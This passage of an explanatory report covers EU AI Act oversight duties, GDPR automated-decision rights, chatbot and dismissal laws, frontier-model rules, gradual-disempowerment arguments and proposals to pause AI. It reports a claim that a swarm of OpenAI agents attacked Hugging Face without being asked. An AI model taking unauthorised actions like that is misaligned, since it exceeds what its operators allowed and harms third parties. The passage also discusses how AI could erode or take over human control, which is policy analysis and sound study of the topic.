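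Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As a built-in measure, hiring software might keep the "reject" button inactive until the recruiter opens the application. The provider might also tell employers to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections.

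The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies each clause to hiring.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What a recruiter might need |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A warning that the software handles career breaks badly, and monthly figures on whom it ranks low |
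| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training that includes examples of confident but wrong rankings |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A clear statement of whether "62" is a probability, a percentile or a number of points |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move an applicant back onto the shortlist |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A way to halt the ranking without losing any applications |

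The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

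Article 14 legally requires much of what advocates of human-centred design ask for, including the controls that Herrmann describes. But it mainly requires the provider to make oversight possible. It sets no minimum time for reviewing each application, and clause 4(b) calls for awareness of automation bias without requiring anyone to measure or reduce it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unequally the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer sets the recruiter's workload and targets, which may matter more.

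### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would help the benefits clerk who has 15 seconds for each application, because an office that never allowed her to overrule the software would breach the requirement for authority. It is less clear whether she could insist on more time, because "support" might not include it and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

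Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, so that a person who disputes a decision has some chance of finding out what happened. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers in the listed areas must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This addresses the ignorance that the UK committee found.

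In July 2026 the EU weakened a related duty on AI literacy. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the amended text, as shown in Osborne Clarke's comparison, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

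Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, what specific risks those groups face, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A public hospital that uses ranking software to hire nurses would have to do this, but an ordinary private supermarket using similar software would not.

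This assessment is the deployer duty closest to human in command, because it makes an organisation consider a system's wider effects before using it. But the article does not require the deployer to consult the people affected, or to abandon the system if the assessment is unfavourable.

### Explanations and automated decisions

The law also gives affected people some rights they can use themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system about a decision based on its output, and the deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A manual for businesses on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium,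 2025) links explanation to redress, as Shneiderman does.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the outcome.

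The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, since an organisation could say that a human made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a version of this problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

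The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would have been a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but would not have had to explain it to the woman under the rules on automated decisions, while the bank had made the decision but probably couldn't explain the score. The test is therefore how much the score actually influenced the outcome, regardless of who formally signs the refusal.

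In February 2025 the same court clarified what an explanation must give people. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is similar to Shneiderman's idea of letting mortgage applicants vary the loan and see how the result changes.

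### A job application under the EU rules

For example, a software firm launching a new system to rank job applicants in spring 2028 must, as the provider, manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The firm must then assess for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements. No outside body has to examine hiring software before it goes on sale.

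A private delivery company buys the system to help it choose warehouse supervisors. As the deployer, it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the results, appoint a suitable overseer and tell applicants that it uses the system. It doesn't need to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

The company receives 600 applications, and its recruiter reads the 60 that the software ranks highest. One applicant comes 214th, largely because she spent 18 months out of work caring for her father. The company rejects her, and she asks for an explanation under Article 86. The company tells her that the software ranked all the applications, that nobody read hers and that her career break lowered her score.

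She now has something specific to challenge. If women take such breaks more often than men, she might have a claim under equality law. She could also invoke Article 22 of the GDPR and ask for a person to reconsider her application. The company might reply that its recruiter chose the final shortlist. The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning seems to apply here, because the score determined the outcome of 540 applications before the recruiter looked at any of them.

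None of this guarantees her the job or even an interview, and the company may already have hired someone by the time it answers. The AI Act itself gives her no right to compensation. She also has to ask for the explanation, and most rejected applicants may not bother.

If the company had rejected her in December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 would not yet have applied to it, but she could still have relied on the GDPR and equality law. If a chatbot had interviewed her, the AI Act's transparency rules would also have required that she be able to tell it was a machine. Those rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, as FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, reminded its members.

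### Chatbots and dismissals

The rules on high-risk systems mostly concern institutions that make decisions about people. Chatbots designed to act like friends or partners pose a different risk, because months of conversation with them might influence how users see themselves and other people. China and California have written rules specifically for these products.

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contact or control them psychologically. It also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required a human to take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. The draft treated emotional dependence as a harm in itself, whereas the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires a distorted decision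 and significant harm. But the draft also gave providers a reason to monitor users' emotions closely, which could reduce people's control over their private lives.

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a child, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. SB 243 leaves adults largely free to decide how they use these products, and it does little about a chatbot that identifies itself as AI but constantly agrees with its user.

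In September 2026, California also banned employers from firing people on the basis of AI alone. Someone who is fired can lose their income and, in the United States, often their health insurance, which is a clear reason to require a human decision. As with the GDPR, the law's effect depends largely on how much a human has to contribute before a decision no longer counts as AI-only. The federal government's opposition to state AI rules makes the future of such laws less certain.

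### Frontier models and collective control

Besides the individual rights described so far, other rules address risks to society as a whole, including the risk that people lose control of AI systems altogether. These rules apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks, two of which directly concern disempowerment: loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation,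 which covers a model's ability to change the beliefs or behaviour of many people at once.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way, and those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The developer still does much of the evaluation, so a regulator may learn about a dangerous capability only if the developer looks for it and reports it honestly. Illinois has passed a law that also requires audits of frontier developers. How much an audit reveals will depend on the auditor's independence and access to the model. The EU's advisers similarly asked in their joint statement for evaluation capacity that doesn't depend on the companies.

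Bryson puts more weight on the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and began to take effect in 2023. It requires platforms to identify the risks of their own services, including how they recommend posts and target advertisements, and lets the authorities check their work. This matters for collective control because citizens will find it harder to govern themselves if they can't tell why they see one story and not another. Bryson calls the AI Act "almost an afterthought" by comparison, though she credits it with treating digital products as products under the law.

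The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has gone furthest in naming democracy as something to protect. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join must seek to protect their democratic processes, including fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. They also commit to respecting human dignity and individual autonomy, and to providing remedies when AI systems violate human rights.

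The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It covers public authorities fully but lets each state decide how to address risks from private companies, and it exempts national security. Its duties are general, so its effect depends largely on the laws each state passes to carry them out.

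### What applies and from when

Many of the AI Act's most important protections don't apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products a year later. The EU changed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

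The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products, a delay of 12 months. When it proposed the Omnibus, the European Commission said its consultations had revealed problems that could jeopardise the Act's application. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards that show providers how to comply. This is reasonable, since without them a provider would have to guess what "effectively overseen" means for its product. But the people affected must wait longer for protection, and the EU's advisers warned in November against compromising existing legislation.

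The table lists the main start dates. Everything up to and including 2 December 2026 applies by the end of that year.

| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR Article 22 on solely automated decisions |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act bans on manipulation, exploitation and other practices; AI literacy duty, which the EU weakened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for new general-purpose models; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
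| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 243 on companion chatbots |
| 15 July 2026 | China's measures on human-like AI services |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act transparency rules; enforcement powers for national authorities; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act bans on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 26 and 27 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and welfare |
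| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86. The right formally began on 2 August 2026, because Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU delayed. But it covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. An applicant who requested an explanation before then might be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

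No authority has yet been able to enforce Article 14, so nobody can observe its effect as a binding duty. Some companies may comply early, and studies of human reviewers can suggest whether it is likely to work.

Even after December 2027, the rules will not cover every system. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start. These systems come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring system from 2026 for years without Article 14 applying to it.

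## The case that protecting individuals is not enough

Some researchers think that people could lose control of their society even if the EU's delayed rules applied today, every provider and deployer obeyed them, and every AI product met the standards of human-centred design. Under those conditions, a rejected job applicant could find out why software ranked her low, and a family could get a wrong refusal of benefits reversed. But most of these safeguards protect a person dealing with one system, whereas people's collective influence may depend largely on companies and governments needing them.

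Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this argument at length. They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. (The word more often describes an AI system that does what its developers intend.) Their argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
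2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long without suffering for it.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
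5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one can mean losing it over the others.
6. If several systems drift away from people's interests together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the worst case they could struggle even to survive.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument depends most on the second step. People have influence because others rely on their work, but they rarely notice it because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because the customer has money, and most customers earn their money by working. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and, without large-scale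 redistribution, much of their influence over what the economy produces. They could still strike or boycott, but neither would cost a company much.

Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials. They also need most people to obey the law willingly, because constant coercion is expensive. These needs have given even autocrats a reason to educate their populations and sometimes to extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which an automated force might never do.

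The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource. Such a state depends less on its citizens' taxes and can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia, which is a better example of a country whose citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government.

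Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds and attention to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could sustain such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early sign of this in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. But Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the sharing.

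### Why institutions would stop needing people

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that has a person check every investment or purchase will be slower than a rival that lets software decide. AI systems can work around the clock, and a company can copy a good one for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software.

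Expecting AI to replace human workers can make it happen sooner. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts may decide against becoming a translator. Law firms then find fewer translators and buy translation software sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

Regulation can remove some of the competitive pressure within one market, for example by requiring every employer to review rejected job applications. Competition between countries is harder to regulate. If some countries give up economic growth to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

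All of this assumes that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. If people keep an advantage in a large share of important work, the third step fails, or at least takes much longer.

### How a loss in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that politics cannot be counted on to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct politics, because these systems can influence one another harmfully as easily as helpfully. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes.

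A correction can also move the problem somewhere else. In the imagined town whose factory replaces its workers, the government might tax the factory's profits and pay the former workers an income. This is probably much better than doing nothing, since they could pay their rent. But they would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. A later government could threaten their payments to silence them, and would lose little revenue if they stopped cooperating.

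Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer and enjoy better public services while their share of influence shrinks. This would be harder to notice than absolute disempowerment, since most economic statistics would look good. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

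### When every system is lawful and obedient

The town could reach this point without anyone breaking a rule. The factory uses compliant hiring software with a competent overseer and explains its decisions to any applicant who asks, but it advertises fewer jobs each year. The news site discloses that a language model writes its articles. The council's budget software has a clear override button, but councillors rarely press it because the software's drafts are better than their own.

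The EU's AI Act gives nobody a right to object on the grounds that a factory no longer needs workers. The EU's code of practice for frontier models covers loss of control, but mainly loss of control over the model itself. Even if every model in a town shut down when told to, the town council could still find that none of its staff could draft a budget without them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that nobody would be responsible for preventing this, because humanity as a whole doesn't have managers and objectives as a company does. It has no central authority and no deliberately designed way to correct its course, so it can lose control through many separate decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible. Putting a human in command of each system doesn't solve this, because the factory's managers have no authority outside the factory.

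Anderson, Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish failures of institutions from faults in a model's behaviour. Suppose a million people have their AI assistants write to a planning office, and every letter is polite, honest and lawful. There would be no reason for a safety filter to block any of them, but the office could no longer read what the public sends it.

An economic model described by MIT shows how AI that helps each person can harm everyone. People get good answers from AI and so put less effort into learning, but their learning builds the knowledge that everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, it may not recover. This result is theoretical, but it contradicts the assumption that more accurate answers must be good for society.

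### Measuring who can decide

Knowing whether people are losing collective influence requires a way to measure it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research institute RAND, propose a method in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux track three things: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

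- **Disenfranchisement**: fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement**: AI systems join the groups that decide.
- **Agenda control**: AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

A five-person town committee that decides by majority illustrates the measures. Any three members can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. If the council abolishes two seats because software now does their work, any two of the remaining three members can settle a question, so there are only three minimal coalitions. The committee is still entirely human, but fewer people share its power.

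If the council instead gives seats to AI systems, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same and their composition changes.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members out of five, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can be sure of winning only if all three agree, because only one of the ten possible three-member majorities is all human. If both AI members run on the same model and always vote alike, they decide the result whenever the people split two to one. If each person voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, this would happen in three votes out of four on average.

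### Choosing what the committee sees

Now suppose that all five members are people again. The council can afford only one project: a library, a bus service or a park. Software chooses which two of these the members vote on. Two members prefer the library, then the bus, then the park. Two prefer the bus, then the park, then the library. The fifth prefers the park, then the library, then the bus.

| Projects the software puts forward | Vote | Winner |
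|---|---|---|
| Library and bus | 3 to 2 | Library |
| Bus and park | 4 to 1 | Bus |
| Park and library | 3 to 2 | Park |

Any of the three projects can win, depending on which one the software leaves out, although nobody's preferences have changed and every vote is free and fair. This can happen even if the software isn't aiming for a particular result. It might drop the bus because of a rough cost estimate.

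Counting the seats would still give ten all-human coalitions. But three members can't choose the bus if the software has removed it, so a proper count would include the software in every coalition. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people may never learn which options they have lost. A rule that let any two members restore a project would help only if they could see the full list.

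In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If the council let one AI system settle every question, that system would be the coalition. But having only one minimal coalition doesn't by itself show that people have lost power, because that also depends on who is in it. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition too, and it consists of all the jurors.

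Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems might be too complicated and expensive. The first reason follows from what it means to be the only decisive coalition. The other two depend on the particular institution, such as whether the council has kept anyone who can draft a budget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

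The model does not separate people who decide only on paper from those who exercise judgement. A councillor who approves every draft counts as human, just like one who reads it carefully. The interview suggests practical signs to watch for: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. The clerk with 15 seconds for each application would look much less powerful on these measures than on a list of who signs the decisions.

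### Safeguards for collective influence

The main proposals go beyond protecting one person from one decision. They are a mix of ethical regulation, tax policy, and good practice that a law could make compulsory.

| Proposal | What it could mean in the town | Is it ethical regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum human participation | People hold at least four of the committee's five seats | Yes, if the law requires it |
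| Limits on AI autonomy and ownership | Software can't spend public money by itself, and no AI system can own shares in the factory | Yes |
| Tracking who decides | The council publishes how often councillors change the draft budget | Only if a law or code requires it |
| Preserved capacity to reverse | Staff draft one budget in four without the software | Only if a law or code requires it |
| Taxes on AI revenue | The factory pays a levy that supports jobs for people | No, this is tax policy |

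Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum level of human participation for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. Such a minimum would allow two AI members on the committee of five if it required every winning coalition to include a person, but only one if it required people to form a majority of every winning coalition.

They also want developers and governments to test how AI systems affect human decision-making, as they already test for cyber risks. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. They want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. If the council discovered through such a check that nobody could draft a budget, it might still have time to train someone.

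Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy and ownership, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. But they expect such limits to be mostly temporary, because companies have more reason to avoid a limit the more it costs them, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

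A tax on AI could pay for people's needs without making the government depend on its citizens again. The token tax proposal would tax AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and its supporters want it passed while governments still have an incentive to serve their citizens. But a government that lived on this tax would resemble a rentier state. Giving people shares in AI companies, or a direct claim on the revenue that a government can't easily withdraw, might avoid some of this problem.

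In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes stronger measures: constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that plan ahead, compulsory human deliberation on the most important decisions, and barriers against using economic power to gain political influence. He accepts that these would waste resources. In his simulation, measures such as procedures for contesting decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. Those figures come from equations he chose, not from observations of real institutions, so they illustrate his theory but don't confirm it.

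Another approach gives the public a part in building AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that developers make collective decisions throughout a model's training, and that social choice theory can help judge how fairly those decisions combine people's views. Residents might, for example, vote on how the council's software should weigh a bus service against a library. This would give them some control over the agenda, if the council had to follow the result.

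Critics who say that regulation is not enough often want more regulation, aimed at institutions as well as individuals. Some go further and want to slow AI development.

### Did institutions ever serve people well?

The first step of the argument may overstate how much influence people gain when existing institutions depend on their labour. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people's labour but gave them almost no say. Keeping people economically necessary therefore won't guarantee them influence.

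Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that existing institutions are just, and they acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. They argue that even the worst systems have relied on people, which left people some influence and meant that systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This claim is weaker than saying that institutions are "fairly aligned", and easier to defend.

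The objection still matters for choosing remedies. Free and enslaved workers were both necessary, and much of the difference between them was legal, since free workers could leave, organise and eventually vote. This suggests that rights can do more to preserve influence than the argument implies. A defender of the argument could answer that workers won many of those rights because employers and governments needed workers, and that people who are no longer needed may be unable to keep their rights.

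### Could ownership and votes replace labour?

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could stay powerful without working. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between them may keep wages low, and governments can tax those wages heavily. People with money would still decide which films, articles and products succeed. If AI systems do what their users want, the leaders of powerful countries and companies could ask them for honest advice and would have strong reasons to avoid losing control.

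One reply is that owning something doesn't guarantee control of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so people who live on investments need the state to stay on their side. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but they couldn't do so if AI had replaced human workers.

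Formal authority can also outlast the power behind it. The British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The example is weaker evidence that rulers lose power without noticing, because the monarchy's decline included a civil war, and Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649.

Davidson's objection is strongest against the claim that everyone would lose influence. He estimates that this outcome, with AI systems that do what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people intend. However, he agrees that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital and that governments might stop serving the rest. For most people, that would still mean losing their society's ability to direct itself, though to other people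 instead of to AI. Remedies would therefore have to focus on ownership and political power.

He also doubts that handing decisions to AI is always bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-behaved AI system might serve them better. Someone who cares only about results may agree, but even they would have a reason to preserve some human control, because the people affected would still need a way to find out whether the results were good and to change course if they weren't.

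### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as too passive, describing how losses reinforce one another but leaving out the forces that would slow or reverse them. Societies argue about new technologies, form movements against them and sometimes change direction. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive. California's ban on firing people based on AI alone is a small example of such resistance.

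Davidson argues that because disempowerment is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can use AI to help them respond. He considers other risks more urgent, since a sudden takeover might leave no time to react.

This works only if people can recognise the loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not, at least in culture. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed it, people might feel that their own tastes had changed and see no reason to object. Elections and boycotts would then not correct the problem. This is possible, but the argument needs care because it could be used to treat both complaint and contentment as evidence of disempowerment. It helps to have measures that don't depend on whether people feel a loss, such as how much widely read material is written by people, or whether people make the same choices after a month without AI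 recommendations.

People also have to resist while they still have the means to. The factory's workers may win an agreement if they strike when half their jobs are left, but if they wait until only ten remain, they will need the council or the courts to act for them.

### Could AI give citizens more influence?

AI might also make people more powerful. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* imagines a huge legislature in which each person's AI system represents their views, debates with millions of others and votes. The system would ask its owner to vote directly on the issues they cared about most. A paper published by IE University argues that the same capabilities that can erode democracy could strengthen it if people designed and governed them differently. Even Boudreaux says his own agency has grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never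 expected to be able to build.

Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully. Such delegates could help a resident who has no time to read a 300-page budget, but they would also be a form of AI enfranchisement. If most of them ran on models from two companies, a small change to one model could shift millions of votes at once. People would need to be able to inspect how their delegate voted, correct it and switch providers.

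Better tools also don't replace lost bargaining power. A resident with an excellent AI assistant could find a mistake in the council's budget and write a persuasive objection in minutes, but the factory could use the same technology to answer it. The residents could still vote the councillors out. Whether that would be enough depends on whether governments keep obeying election results when they no longer need the voters for anything else, and no country has yet been in that position.

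## The cases for slowing AI development and for lighter regulation

The remedies described so far would mostly govern AI systems while companies keep building more capable ones. Some researchers and politicians think such rules cannot keep up, and that governments therefore have to limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves. Others think that AI spreads slowly enough for ordinary institutions to keep control of it, and that broad rules written in advance do more harm than they prevent.

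### Why oversight might fall behind

A recruiter can read a job application, but someone supervising a thousand software agents that write code around the clock could read only a fraction of their work and might not understand the most advanced parts.

Lawmaking is slow as well. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules for hiring software don't apply until December 2027. AI can change a lot in that time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

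The gap could widen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to study any of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that this process had begun across the industry. He also wrote that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, though he gives no calculation.

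### Bans, pauses and slowdowns

People often use "pause" for several different proposals, which would stop different things and need different checks.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends it | What outsiders must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Development of a defined kind of system | Agreed conditions, or nothing | That nobody in any country is building one |
| Conditional pause | Work on advanced models when a safeguard fails or is missing | Proof that the safeguard works | That work has really stopped, and that the repair is sound |
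| Coordinated slowdown | Nothing, but every developer moves more slowly | Safeguards catching up | How fast each developer is moving |

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement lists disempowerment among the dangers. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according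 to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. This support is unusually wide, but it does not settle who would judge whether scientists agree.

In September 2026, US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

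A ban on AI systems that would outperform everyone has to define them before anyone has built one. Inspectors can't test a future system, so they would need a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But if researchers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, the limit would have to fall, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites. An American law also couldn't stop a laboratory in China, so a lasting ban would need an international agreement.

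A conditional pause needs less agreement in advance, because one company or regulator can start it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Checking such a pause requires access to the company's computers and staff. Without that access, the public has to take the company's word that work has stopped and that it is safe to resume.

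Development continues under a coordinated slowdown, or "pacing". Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine. Pacing may be easier to accept than a ban, but it is harder to measure, because an inspector can more easily see whether a training run is happening than whether research is moving at an agreed speed.

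### Why companies want others to slow down too

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if they all cooperated. A company that slows alone loses customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to race unless somebody can check that all of them have slowed.

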